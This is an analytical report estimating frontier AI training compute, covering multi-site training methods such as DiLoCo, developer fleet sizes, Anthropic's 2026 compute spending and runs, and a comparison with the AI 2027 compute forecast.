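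The clearest long-distance case is a May 2025 test in which, according to Epoch AI, Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart, using a similar form of data parallelism. That model's gradient is about a sixth the size of the one in the example above. The test shows that a large model can be trained across that distance, but not that anyone has used the approach for a months-long frontier run.

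### Microsoft's linked Fairwater sites

Microsoft has gone furthest in building for long-distance training. In November 2025 it announced that it had connected its new Fairwater data center in Atlanta to the first Fairwater site, in Wisconsin, and to older supercomputers. GeekWire puts the two Fairwater sites roughly 700 miles apart, so a signal takes at least 5.6 milliseconds to travel between them. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated optical network for AI and says the company added over 120,000 miles of fiber across the United States in a year.

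Microsoft says it is linking sites because large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space at any one facility. In *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Microsoft general manager Alistair Speirs says that "it's a network of sites supporting that one job". The company also says that the network will support training models with hundreds of trillions of parameters. The link, at least, could be modest for a model of that size. The gradient of a 200-trillion-parameter model is 3,200 Tbit, so sending it every 30 seconds would take about 107 Tbit/s, or a little over two fiber pairs.

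The Wisconsin site wasn't running when Microsoft made the announcement, though. Epoch AI records no computing capacity there as late as January 2026. The site had 450,000 H100e by April, when it went live, according to The Energy Mag's *Microsoft’s $3.3B Fairwater AI Data Center Goes Live Ahead of Schedule* (2026). So the two sites could not have trained a model together for at least the first two months after the announcement, and probably not for the first five.

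Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft Azure, said in November 2025 that developers need to be able to train across multiple regions, but that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". If he was right, GPT-4.5 and the Gemini models either stayed within one region or didn't need to leave it. Microsoft has not published the capacity of the Atlanta–Wisconsin link or named any model trained on both sites. The hardware for a long-distance run of frontier size exists, but there is no public example of one.

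### Synchronizing less often

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, is a training method that lets sites work separately for many steps at a time. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2023. Each site starts with the same weights (the model's parameters) and trains on its own data for H steps. The sites then compare how far their weights have moved and make one joint adjustment:

**Δ = average over sites of (old shared weights − the site's new weights)**

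**new shared weights = outer update(old shared weights, Δ)**

DiLoCo's outer update treats the difference Δ as a gradient and applies it with momentum, which carries over part of the previous adjustments. This gives much better models than simply subtracting Δ, which would produce the average of the sites' weights. Every site then continues from the new shared weights.

Synchronizing every H steps divides the total traffic by H, but the remaining traffic still arrives in one burst. A 2025 version called Streaming DiLoCo splits the weights into fragments and synchronizes them at different times. It also lets training continue while a fragment is in transit, with little loss of quality if the delay is only a few steps. With 24 fragments and H = 24, the two-trillion-parameter model above would need a steady 44 Gbit/s instead of more than 1 Tbit/s.

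Both versions still make every site wait for the slowest one. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. In their system, groups of chips called learners train at their own pace and send fragments to a central synchronizer. The synchronizer can proceed with a single learner's update, but it waits briefly for others when there is time. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more tokens since the last exchange.

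They compared this with ordinary data parallelism on dense models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters and on sparse models with up to 3.8 billion active parameters. Their longest run trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. Without hardware failures, the model averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks and 58.8% on vision benchmarks, compared with 70.1% and 58.7% for data parallelism. Those differences are about as large as the variation between ordinary runs.

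In a test with two generations of Google chips, however, the method's score on vision benchmarks fell from 37.6% to 25.7% when it didn't wait for slower learners. Adding a short wait brought the score back to 37.0%.

These were mostly simulations of distant sites or failing hardware, but *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) also reports a real multi-site run. Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2–5 Gbit/s, more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization would have allowed. In a simulation of eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 Gbit/s, compared with 198 Gbit/s for data parallelism.

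The 5-billion-parameter run took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/17,000 of the estimate for Grok 4. Douillard and colleagues found that the method performs better relative to data parallelism as models grow. This is encouraging, but a trend across models with 2 to 9 billion parameters is weak evidence about models with trillions.

Newer variants haven't closed the gap. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, which replaces exact synchronization with an approximate form that tolerates delays, covers models of up to about a billion parameters. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) looks for better ways to combine the sites' weights. It describes DiLoCo's final performance as comparable to that of data-parallel training, so DiLoCo has a good reputation among researchers. It is unknown whether any developer has used DiLoCo for a frontier model.

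DiLoCo could also increase the size of a run on a single site by reducing the time lost to chip failures. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. In simulations by Douillard and colleagues, such a cluster spends 58% of its time on useful work under data parallelism, even when it can drop the failed chips and continue. Dividing the cluster into eight learners raises that to 88%. Douillard's announcement shows a wider gap, 27% against 88%, because its data-parallel baseline has to stop for each failure. The simulated failure rate is deliberately high, so these percentages are not estimates for any real cluster.

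Douillard and colleagues also tested adding chips temporarily during training, as a developer might when customer demand drops at night. The total amount of computation stayed the same. Ideally, quadrupling the chips for half of that computation would cut the training time to 62.5% of the original. They reported 62% with their method and 80% with data parallelism. Spare chips at scattered sites can therefore contribute almost fully, at least to a model of 2 billion parameters.

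### Reinforcement learning over long distances

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites because much of the computation goes into generating samples, the model's attempts at tasks. A site that generates samples needs a recent copy of the weights and a supply of tasks, but nothing from the other sites while it works. It also sends back little data. If each token and its probability together take 8 bytes, a batch of 60 million tokens is about half a gigabyte, or 1/8,000 of the gradient in the earlier example.

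Updating the weights is harder to split across sites, because all the chips doing it have to combine their gradients before the next step. A developer can update the weights at one site and periodically send them to the others. For a two-trillion-parameter model, sending them every hour would take about 9 Gbit/s. The other sites would then generate samples from weights up to an hour old, plus the time in transit, so the training method has to work despite the difference between those weights and the current ones. Epoch AI also says that generating samples and synthetic data is easier to parallelize than pretraining, and cites Prime Intellect's work on decentralized reinforcement learning.

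This changes how much of the compute has to be in one place. Suppose the largest site has a fraction c of the chips intended for the reinforcement learning stage, and a fraction g of that stage's chip time goes into generating samples. If the other sites can only generate samples, then:

**contiguity factor = c ÷ (1 − g), up to a maximum of 1**

If the largest site has half the chips and generating samples takes a fifth of the time, the factor is 0.63. If generating samples takes half the time or more, the factor is 1, and the developer can use every chip. The formula doesn't apply to pretraining, which generates no samples. But as reinforcement learning takes up more of each run, the size of the largest site should limit training less.

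### Ten gigawatts on 23 sites

In October 2025, Epoch AI published a design for a multi-site training run that would use 10 gigawatts of power, about ten times as much as the computing equipment at any one site uses today. The design would put a data center beside each of 23 gas power plants in the eastern half of the United States, which have 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity each. A 4,800 km ring of fiber would connect the data centers.

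The sites hold 3.7 million Nvidia Blackwell chips. At 30% utilization, these would perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, a hundred times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. Epoch AI assumes a sparse model with 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token, and 2,000 trillion training tokens. With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, the run would take 1.8 million steps of just under 5 seconds each.

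To keep the slowdown below 5%, the sites have to synchronize within a quarter of a second. Signal travel time takes up 24 milliseconds of that. Sending the gradients takes another 190 milliseconds if each link carries 6,000 Tbit/s, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Even so, the network would cost only about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the chips.

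The design depends heavily on the batch size. Beyond a certain point, called the critical batch size, adding tokens to a batch hardly improves the gradient and wastes computation. Epoch AI gets its batch size of 1.1 billion tokens by extrapolating a published trend to a far larger dataset. DeepSeek V3's largest batch was 63 million tokens. If this run had the same limit, it would need 32 million steps of 0.27 seconds each, and synchronization would add around 80% to the training time unless it could overlap with computation. More bandwidth could remove only part of that delay, because the signal's travel time alone would be 9% of each step. A DiLoCo-style method would avoid the problem, if it works at that size.

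The case for multi-site training is entirely an engineering argument, and it assumes coordination within each site. Epoch AI itself expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get the power, because using several sites requires more permits, adds points of failure and complicates the software. It thinks they will turn to multi-site runs mainly above 10 gigawatts. Microsoft linked its Fairwater sites long before reaching that scale, so the threshold may be lower, at least for building the network.

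### Limits inside the cluster

Even on one site, a run can't grow indefinitely. To finish a larger run in the same time, a developer has to use more chips. Each chip then gets a smaller piece of the work and spends more of its time moving data to and from its own memory and to other chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modeled this for three-month runs on H100s in servers of eight, and found that utilization starts to drop noticeably at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for dense models and 7 × 10^28 FLOP for sparse ones. At 40% utilization, a three-month run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP would need about 6.5 million H100s.

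Past that point, extra chips help less and less. Latency, the minimum delay for each operation, eventually sets a hard limit because layers and training steps must run in sequence. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a delay of 9 microseconds for each matrix multiplication and its associated communication. A model with 100 layers, each with two multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, then needs at least 3.6 milliseconds per step. About 2.2 billion such steps fit in three months. With 4 million tokens per batch, the run can process at most 8.6 × 10^15 tokens. Under the common rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, the model would have 4.3 × 10^14 parameters and take about 2 × 10^31 FLOP to train.

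| Constraint | Size of run at which it binds |
|---|---|
| Largest single site in late 2026, for 100 days at 30% utilization | 3 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Data movement between and within H100s, dense model | 2 × 10^28 |
| Data movement between and within H100s, sparse model | 7 × 10^28 |
| Power at a single campus by 2030 | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Latency begins to reduce utilization | 3 × 10^30 |
| Latency makes a larger run impossible | 2 × 10^31 |

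The power figure comes from an earlier forecast by Epoch AI, which expected campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030 and thought a network of sites could use 2 to 45 gigawatts. The size of the largest site is therefore the tightest limit, at about one-seventh of the lowest data-movement limit.

Those limits are very uncertain. In the simple version of the model, the maximum grows with the square of the batch size, so using 63 million tokens per batch instead of 4 million could raise the limit for a dense model about 250 times. The most optimistic assumption about batch sizes that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered raises the limit for H100s from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP. They also ignored chip failures, which would lower the limit. Newer hardware should raise it, because Blackwell racks connect 72 chips at high speed instead of eight. Data movement inside the cluster probably doesn't limit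 estimates for runs of the size possible in 2026.

### The contiguity factor in each case

None of these cases provides a measured contiguity factor, because nobody outside the companies knows how large a run they would have attempted with unlimited connections. The cases do show whether training was actually limited to a single site, and the largest site's share of the chips is a lower bound on the share the developer could have connected.

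GPT-4.5's training run used between 40,000 and 100,000 chips, and the largest known OpenAI site held about 58,000 H100e soon after the run. If the run used 100,000 chips, the factor for confining it to one site would have been at most 0.58. In Epoch AI's data, Fairwater's Atlanta site grows to 740,000 H100e in June 2026, alongside 450,000 at the Wisconsin site. The factor for a run meant for both sites but confined to Atlanta would be 0.62.

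| Case | Largest site's share | Factor it supports | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini models | Unknown | About 1 for nearby sites | Completed frontier runs |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.58 to 1 | About 1, distance unknown | Completed frontier run |
| Nvidia's two-site test | Unknown | Close to 1 over 1,000 km | Test of a 340-billion-parameter model |
| Fairwater, mid-2026 | 0.62 | 0.62 to 1 | Working sites and an announced link |
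| Decoupled DiLoCo | About 0.25, if the four regions were equal | Close to 1 | Completed run of a 12-billion-parameter model |
| Epoch AI's 23 sites | 0.08 | 0.95 | Engineering argument |

The 0.95 accounts for a 5% delay, which is strictly speaking a loss of utilization, since all the chips are connected. An estimator can count the loss in either the utilization factor or the connected-cluster factor, but not both. The same goes for time lost to chip failures.

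A factor near 1 is well supported for a developer whose data centers are close together. If they are in different regions, the factor depends on whether the developer has actually used the links between them for a run of this size. If it has, the penalty is probably small, and a factor like the fixed 0.80–0.95 in one projection to 2040 would be reasonable. Otherwise, the pretraining run is limited to the largest site, and the factor could be 0.6 or lower.

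## The largest runs of 2026, estimated from two directions

By the end of 2025, the largest single site held more than twice as many chips as xAI had for Grok 4, so a developer could attempt a bigger run without linking distant campuses. The size of the run then depended mostly on the developer's total compute and the share that went into one model. For the models of early 2026, outsiders can estimate total compute fairly well but can do little more than guess at that share.

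### Five fleets at the end of 2025

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of how much compute five American developers used in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers.

| Developer | H100e | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own disclosures of electrical power |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
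| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Chip counts at its own campuses |

The central estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the roughly 16 million operating worldwide. OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is well within the margin of error.

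Epoch AI converted the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI disclosed into a number of chips. It first allowed for rounding, errors in the figure, and the chance that the figure includes cooling, which gave a median of 1,950 megawatts of computing equipment. An H100 and its share of the server draw 1,275 watts, and Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment in the building, for a total of 1,453 watts. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs 2,090 watts on the same basis but does 2.53 times as much computation. A megawatt therefore runs 688 H100s or 478 GB200s, the latter equivalent to about 1,210 H100e.

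The compute that 1,950 megawatts can power depends on the mix of chips. It would be 1.3 million H100e if OpenAI had only H100s and 2.4 million if it had only GB200s. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's additions each year matched what Nvidia was selling about a quarter earlier, which gives roughly three chips of the older Hopper generation for every two Blackwells. That mix averages 945 H100e per megawatt, or 1.84 million in total. The full model gives 1.74 million, probably because it also includes some much older and less efficient A100s.

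Epoch AI checked this power-based estimate against OpenAI's spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which at the rental prices of the time implies 1.64 million H100e at the end of the year, with a 90% interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending implies 506,000 H100e and power implies 384,000. Epoch AI trusts the power figures more because the spending method requires inferring a year-end rate from annual totals.

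Epoch AI does a similar conversion for Anthropic, starting from about 1.38 gigawatts and assuming that Amazon's Trainium2 chips draw 52% of it. Trainium2 provides 754 H100e per megawatt and the rest of the fleet provides 977, so the average is 865 and the total is 1.19 million H100e. The power figure comes from a competitor, but some physical evidence supports the result. Anthropic's Amazon campus in Indiana held about 470,000 H100e at the time, and an Amazon site in Mississippi that probably also serves Anthropic held another 200,000. Anthropic also rents a significant number of Google and Nvidia chips.

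### Why DeepMind and Meta are harder to place

Google and Meta own their chips, so outsiders can estimate the size of each company's fleet from chip sales. But they can't see how much of that fleet the company's AI laboratory gets.

Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025 and had 3.4 million of them running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud, but DeepMind's share is spread across both halves. The cloud half includes business customers' use of DeepMind's Gemini models, as well as chips that Google rents to companies such as Anthropic. The internal half includes DeepMind's research, as well as advertising, search and maps. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half, or 46% overall, and thinks anything from a third to two-thirds is plausible.

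Google's research compute is hard to estimate from its accounts. Its parent company, Alphabet, reported $16.8 billion of "Alphabet-level activities" for 2025, most of it apparently for shared AI research, but the total also includes salaries, legal costs and philanthropy. Google also pays far less per unit of computation than OpenAI does, because it designs its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI puts Google's cost at under $1 per H100e-hour. If half of the $16.8 billion went to compute, DeepMind would have had over a million H100e for research alone, which Epoch AI thinks may be too high.

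Meta has the same problem on a smaller scale. It had about 1.7 million H100e running, but it uses many of them to choose posts and advertisements on its social networks, and those systems earn most of its money. Epoch AI estimates that the AI laboratory gets 52% of the fleet, with an interval of 33–81%, and calls the estimate "vibe-sy". The DeepMind and Meta totals are therefore accurate to within a factor of about 1.6, before adding the uncertainty about how much compute went into one run.

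### A run on 300 megawatts

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a preview of a large new model, Claude Mythos, and OpenAI was developing one with the codename Spud. Neither company has published the training compute. The most explicit estimate comes from a commentator in an online discussion that month, who inferred it from the hardware that a leading developer could have spared. The commentator assumed 300 megawatts of chips, which means about 200,000 H100s or 300,000 Trainium2s. Either group has a combined FP8 peak of about 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Three months, or 7.9 million seconds, at 40% utilization then gives:

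**4 × 10^20 × 0.4 × 7.9 × 10^6 ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP**

The conversion from power to chips is sound. At Epoch AI's wattages, those H100s would draw 291 megawatts and the Trainium2s 261. The weak point is the 300 megawatts, which depends on a guess about run concentration. The commentator reasoned that each leading developer had 1 to 2 gigawatts in late 2025 and assumed that one run would get around 300 megawatts of it. Nobody has reported a cluster of that size working on Mythos or Spud.

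Another commentator first estimated that Mythos took around 10^27 FLOP, then cut the estimate to 5 × 10^26. The lower figure assumes that Anthropic's Indiana campus had 500,000 Trainium2 chips and that Anthropic used a third of them for three months at 30% utilization. The two commentators' estimates differ by a factor of about 2.4, because their assumptions differ by a factor of 1.8 in the number of chips and 1.3 in utilization. Epoch AI thinks the campus had around 700,000 Trainium2s by the end of 2025. A third of those, running for three months at 30% utilization, would produce about 7 × 10^26 FLOP.

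A run of this size would also have to suit a model that the developer could afford to serve. The first commentator assumes that the best use of compute is to train on about 120 tokens for every active parameter, for a model that uses an eighth of its parameters on each token. With N active parameters, the standard count of operations becomes:

**FLOP = 6 × N × 120N = 720 N²**

For 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, N is about 1.3 trillion, so the model would have roughly 10 trillion total parameters and train on 160 trillion tokens. At one byte per parameter, it would take up 10 terabytes of memory. A server with eight H100s has 0.64 terabytes and a rack of GB200s has about 14, so a model this big only became practical to serve once developers had the newer racks. Their availability makes the estimate plausible for 2026, but it isn't separate evidence of the run's size, because the number of parameters is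 calculated from the assumed compute.

### The same run in BF16

The 1.3 × 10^27 figure is based on the chips' peak FP8 rate. If the developer trained in BF16 on the same chips, for the same time and at the same utilization, the total would be about 6 × 10^26. Epoch AI's fleet estimates can obscure this difference because they use H100e, a unit defined by 8-bit operations. A fleet of 200,000 H100e has a BF16 peak of only about 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

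The commentator expects developers to use FP8 because Nvidia has made it much faster relative to BF16 in its newest chips. This is a reasonable inference about where training is heading, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has confirmed using FP8 for these models.

The assumed 2026 run would be two and a half times as large as the estimate for Grok 4 if it trained in FP8, but only a quarter larger if it trained in BF16. Chip-hours don't depend on this choice, and by that measure the run is a moderate step up from older ones. Two hundred thousand H100e running for 91 days supply 437 million H100e-hours, which is 1.8 times the 246 million that Epoch AI assumed for Grok 4 and 2.4 times the central estimate for GPT-4.5.

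### Checking the run against the fleet

Two hundred thousand H100e is about 17% of Anthropic's estimated 1.19 million. Since the run lasts a quarter of a year, it would use about 4% of the compute that fleet could supply in a year. For OpenAI, the figures are 11% and 3%.

The 4% is based on the fleet at the end of 2025, so it is about right for a year centered on that date but too low for calendar year 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had only 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024. If the fleet grew exponentially at a steady rate from there to 1.19 million, it averaged about 560,000 during 2025, and the run would take 9% of that year's compute.

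Both percentages are believable. GPT-4.5 took about 6% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, and Grok 4 took about 16% of the chip time that xAI had available in the year before its release. According to press reports, Anthropic spent about 60% of its 2025 compute budget on R&D. If the same held for chip time, 4% of all compute would be 7% of R&D compute, compared with 8% for GPT-4.5. However, if a commentator chose 300 megawatts because it seemed a sensible share of 1 to 2 gigawatts, the percentage would look sensible whether or not the estimate was right.

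A fairer top-down estimate ignores the 300 megawatts and applies a past share to the fleet:

**1.19 million H100e × 60% × 8% ≈ 57,000 H100e for a full year**

At 40% utilization, this comes to 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP in FP8, or 7 × 10^26 in BF16. The estimate includes no contiguity factor, because the 8% comes from a completed run. Anthropic could also have fitted the whole run on one site, since the same work in three months would take about 230,000 H100e, half of what the Indiana campus held.

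This estimate agrees with the hardware estimate more closely than the evidence justifies. If the largest run had instead taken the same share of Anthropic's R&D spending as Claude Opus 4, which was 2–7% by the earlier calculation, the result would be between 4 × 10^26 and 1.2 × 10^27 in FP8.

### Anthropic's compute bill

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 to go public, made its compute spending much easier to follow. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, against $11.6 billion of revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for the first half of the year. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research company, gives the third quarter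 and the first nine months of 2025. Subtraction then gives the first quarter of 2026 and, using Kanchwala's figure of $7.33 billion for all of 2025, the last quarter of 2025.

| Period | Compute and infrastructure expense |
|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $2.3 billion |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $2.0 billion |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $2.9 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $3.3 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $5.6 billion |
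| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion |

For comparison, Anthropic spent $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to You at Epoch AI.

The split between research and serving customers would be the most useful number for estimating a run, but the published totals combine the two. Sacra warns that they include spending beyond serving customers, so dividing revenue by compute expense doesn't give a profit margin. An estimator can turn the problem around and ask what split each possible margin would imply. If compute is the only cost of serving customers, and m is the gross margin (the fraction of revenue left after paying that cost), then:

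**R&D share = 1 − (1 − m) × revenue ÷ compute expense**

| Gross margin | R&D share, first quarter of 2026 | R&D share, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 43% | 17% |
| 70% | 58% | 38% |
| 80% | 72% | 58% |

Epoch AI considered margins of 40–80% for 2025, so the table covers only the upper part of a plausible range. A ten-point change in the margin moves the R&D share by 14 to 21 points. The first quarter matters more for a model announced in early April, and 60% is still a reasonable guess for that quarter, but the totals don't narrow the range. R&D's share probably fell in the second quarter, since revenue more than doubled while compute expense rose by two-thirds, unless the margin also rose by a large amount.

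The spending is more useful as a check on the size of the fleet. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid an average of $1.95 per H100e-hour in 2024 and assumes about $1.34 for large long-term contracts in 2025. At those prices, $3.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 would rent 0.8 million to 1.2 million H100e. Anthropic's fleet was growing, so its average for that quarter should have been above the year-end figure of 1.19 million. Either Anthropic pays less than $1.34, which is possible because it rents so many Amazon and Google chips, or Epoch AI's central estimate of the fleet is a little high.

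At the same prices, the assumed run's 437 million H100e-hours would cost $590 million to $850 million, or 4–6% of the $13.9 billion that Anthropic spent from July 2025 to June 2026. This is consistent with the share of the fleet, and the spending figure comes from company accounts instead of a rival's memo.

The third quarter's spending is harder to convert into chips. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from an amended filing that Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to a charge for donations and to $5.0 billion of compute rented under short-term commitments, at much higher prices than it pays on multi-year contracts. If the short-term chips cost twice as much, the quarter's $9.9 billion would buy only what $7.4 billion buys at long-term prices, and an estimator who applied the long-term price to the whole amount would overstate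 the fleet by a third. Spending rose by 76% from the second quarter to the third, but the number of chips may have risen by far less.

### The estimate with its errors

Each input now needs an error factor, here at roughly 90% confidence. These factors are partly a matter of judgment.

| Input | Value | Error factor |
|---|---|---|
| **From the hardware** | | |
| Chips working on the run | 200,000 H100e | 2 |
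| Duration | 91 days | 1.5 |
| Utilization | 40% | 1.3 |
| **From the fleet** | | |
| Anthropic's fleet | 1.19 million H100e | 1.4 |
| R&D share | 60% | 1.3 |
| Run's share of R&D compute | 8% | 2.5 |
| Utilization | 40% | 1.3 |

An uncertainty of a factor of 2 either way in the number of chips gives a range from 100,000, slightly below the more cautious commentator's assumption, to 400,000, most of the Indiana campus. A factor of 2.5 either way in the run's share gives a range from about 3% to 20%, which covers most of the cases from earlier years. If the errors are independent, the hardware estimate is accurate to within a factor of 2.3 and the fleet estimate to within a factor of 2.8.

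| | From the hardware | From the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| If training used FP8 | 1.3 × 10^27 (5 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^27) | 1.4 × 10^27 (5 × 10^26 to 4 × 10^27) |
| If training used BF16 | 6 × 10^26 (3 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^27) | 7 × 10^26 (2.5 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^27) |

An estimator who doesn't know the format can start halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale and treat the format as another source of error, with a factor of 1.4. For the hardware method, this gives a central estimate of 9 × 10^26 FLOP and a range of about 3.6 × 10^26 to 2.2 × 10^27. If the logarithmic errors follow a bell curve, there is a little over a 40% chance that the run exceeded 10^27 FLOP and about an 85% chance that it exceeded the published estimate for Grok 4.

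Averaging the two estimates wouldn't justify a narrower range, because both assume the same utilization and number format, and the assumed 300 megawatts was itself based on a view of the fleet. Knowing the exact number of chips would reduce the overall uncertainty from a factor of 2.5 to 1.8, while knowing the number format would reduce it only to 2.3.

All these figures leave out most post-training, because the three months are meant to cover pretraining. If Anthropic then spent the same number of chip-hours on reinforcement learning at 10% utilization, the total would rise by a quarter, to about 1.1 × 10^27. That increase is small compared with the other errors, but the reinforcement learning would double the chip time and the cost.

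### The models that followed

No public figures exist for the training compute of GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, the leading models of late 2026. The commentator who proposed 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP later gave the same estimate for Mythos 5 and, less confidently, for GPT-5.5, but relied on the same reasoning about available hardware and had no new disclosure to draw on.

A later Claude model could change the figure without a new pretraining run. Sacra describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as one underlying model with different safeguards, so they count once. Anthropic has not said whether it built them by continuing to train the model behind the Mythos preview or by pretraining a new one. If it continued training, all the compute counts toward a single model under the European Commission's rules, and that model's total has grown since April. Another three months on 200,000 H100e at 15% utilization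 would add nearly 5 × 10^26 FLOP in FP8. If Anthropic pretrained a new model, the two totals stay separate and only the larger counts.

GPT-6 is the clearest candidate to far exceed the estimate for Mythos. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If half went to R&D and one run took 8% of that, as GPT-4.5 did, the run would cost $2 billion. At $1.34 to $2.12 per H100e-hour and 40% utilization, that pays for 3 × 10^27 to 4 × 10^27 FLOP in FP8. Finishing in three months would take 430,000 to 680,000 H100e, so OpenAI would need one of the largest sites in the world or several linked ones. But GPT-5's share was probably under 4%, and at 4% GPT-6 could be close to the estimate for Mythos.

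Gemini 4's training compute is the hardest to estimate, because the uncertainty about DeepMind's fleet adds to all the others. Using a sixth of the fleet for three months would give 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP in FP8, with a range of 1.1 × 10^27 to 2.7 × 10^27 from Epoch AI's interval for the fleet alone. Google also has the most experience of training across buildings and campuses, so the size of its largest site is weak evidence about the size of its largest run. Grok 5 could also be the largest run, if xAI has used enough of Colossus 2 to train it.

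Public data became scarce after early 2025 because the leading developers of 2026 don't publish their models' size and training data the way Meta did for Llama 3.1, or talk about their training hardware as openly as xAI did for Grok 3. They have commercial reasons not to. Forlini reports that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that the cloud companies it rents from are also competitors, and that they may learn about its compute requirements and use that knowledge in their own strategies. A company worried about what its suppliers can infer is unlikely to publish how much compute it trains with.

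The indirect methods have become weaker too. Satellite images and power records can still show the size of a campus, but companies now use a campus to serve customers and train several models at once. Benchmark scores no longer track training compute closely. GPT-5, for example, outperformed GPT-4.5 with a smaller training run.

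## The AI 2027 compute forecast and how it compares with what followed

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a scenario of how AI might develop if progress were very fast. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which trains a series of models called Agent-0, Agent-1 and so on. A supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), estimates how much compute the leading company would have and how large each training run would be, using OpenAI as the example. Most of the factors in these estimates can now be compared with later data.

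### Three factors and a table

Dean put the world's AI compute at 10 million H100e in March 2025 and expected 100 million by the end of 2027, growth of about 2.25-fold a year. This assumes that each year chips become 1.35 times as efficient and chip production grows 1.65-fold. Dean thought production would depend mainly on advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and on the memory itself. Dean expected capacity for both to double each year, but more difficult manufacturing to offset part of the gain.

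In Dean's forecast, the leading company's share of world compute would rise from about 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027, or roughly 1.5-fold a year. Since world compute would grow 2.25 times a year, the company's compute would grow 2.25 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4 times a year. Kumar and Manning used the same 3.4 in their forecast of model counts, but applied it to all AI compute rather than only the leading company's.

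Dean expected the company to spend 40% of its compute on training runs through 2026. The share would then fall to 20% by the end of 2027, as the company used more compute for experiments run by its own AI systems.

| Model | Training period | World compute (H100e) | Company's share | Training share | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 – May 2025 | 10 million | 6% | 40% | 10^27 |
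| Agent-1 | July 2025 – February 2026 | 18 million | 9% | 40% | 4 × 10^27 |
| Agent-2 | April 2026 – March 2027 | 38 million | 14% | 36% | 2 × 10^28 |

For Agent-1, the three factors give 18 million × 9% × 40% = 648,000 H100e. Eight full months are 243 days, or 2.1 × 10^7 seconds. With a 16-bit peak of 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 30% utilization, the run is:

**648,000 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 2.1 × 10^7 ≈ 4.1 × 10^27 FLOP**

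The same calculation gives 1.5 × 10^27 for Agent-0, somewhat above the published figure, and 1.8 × 10^28 for Agent-2. Dean uses 30% utilization for the company's yearly compute budget but 40% in a chart of its growth. Using 40% would raise the Agent-1 estimate to 5.4 × 10^27. A footnote gives assumed rates of 35% for pretraining and 20% for post-training. If the two stages took equal chip time, the Agent-1 estimate would be 3.7 × 10^27.

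AI 2027 assumes that Agent-2's training run uses twenty times as much compute as Agent-0's and ends 22 months later, which is growth of about fivefold a year. This is in line with the recent trend, as Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

### What the table leaves out

Dean's calculation includes neither run concentration nor a contiguity factor. It assigns all the compute the company uses for training in a given period to one model, which is the same as setting both factors to one. The three training periods cover 28 of the 30 months from October 2024 to March 2027, so the company has almost no time to train anything else.

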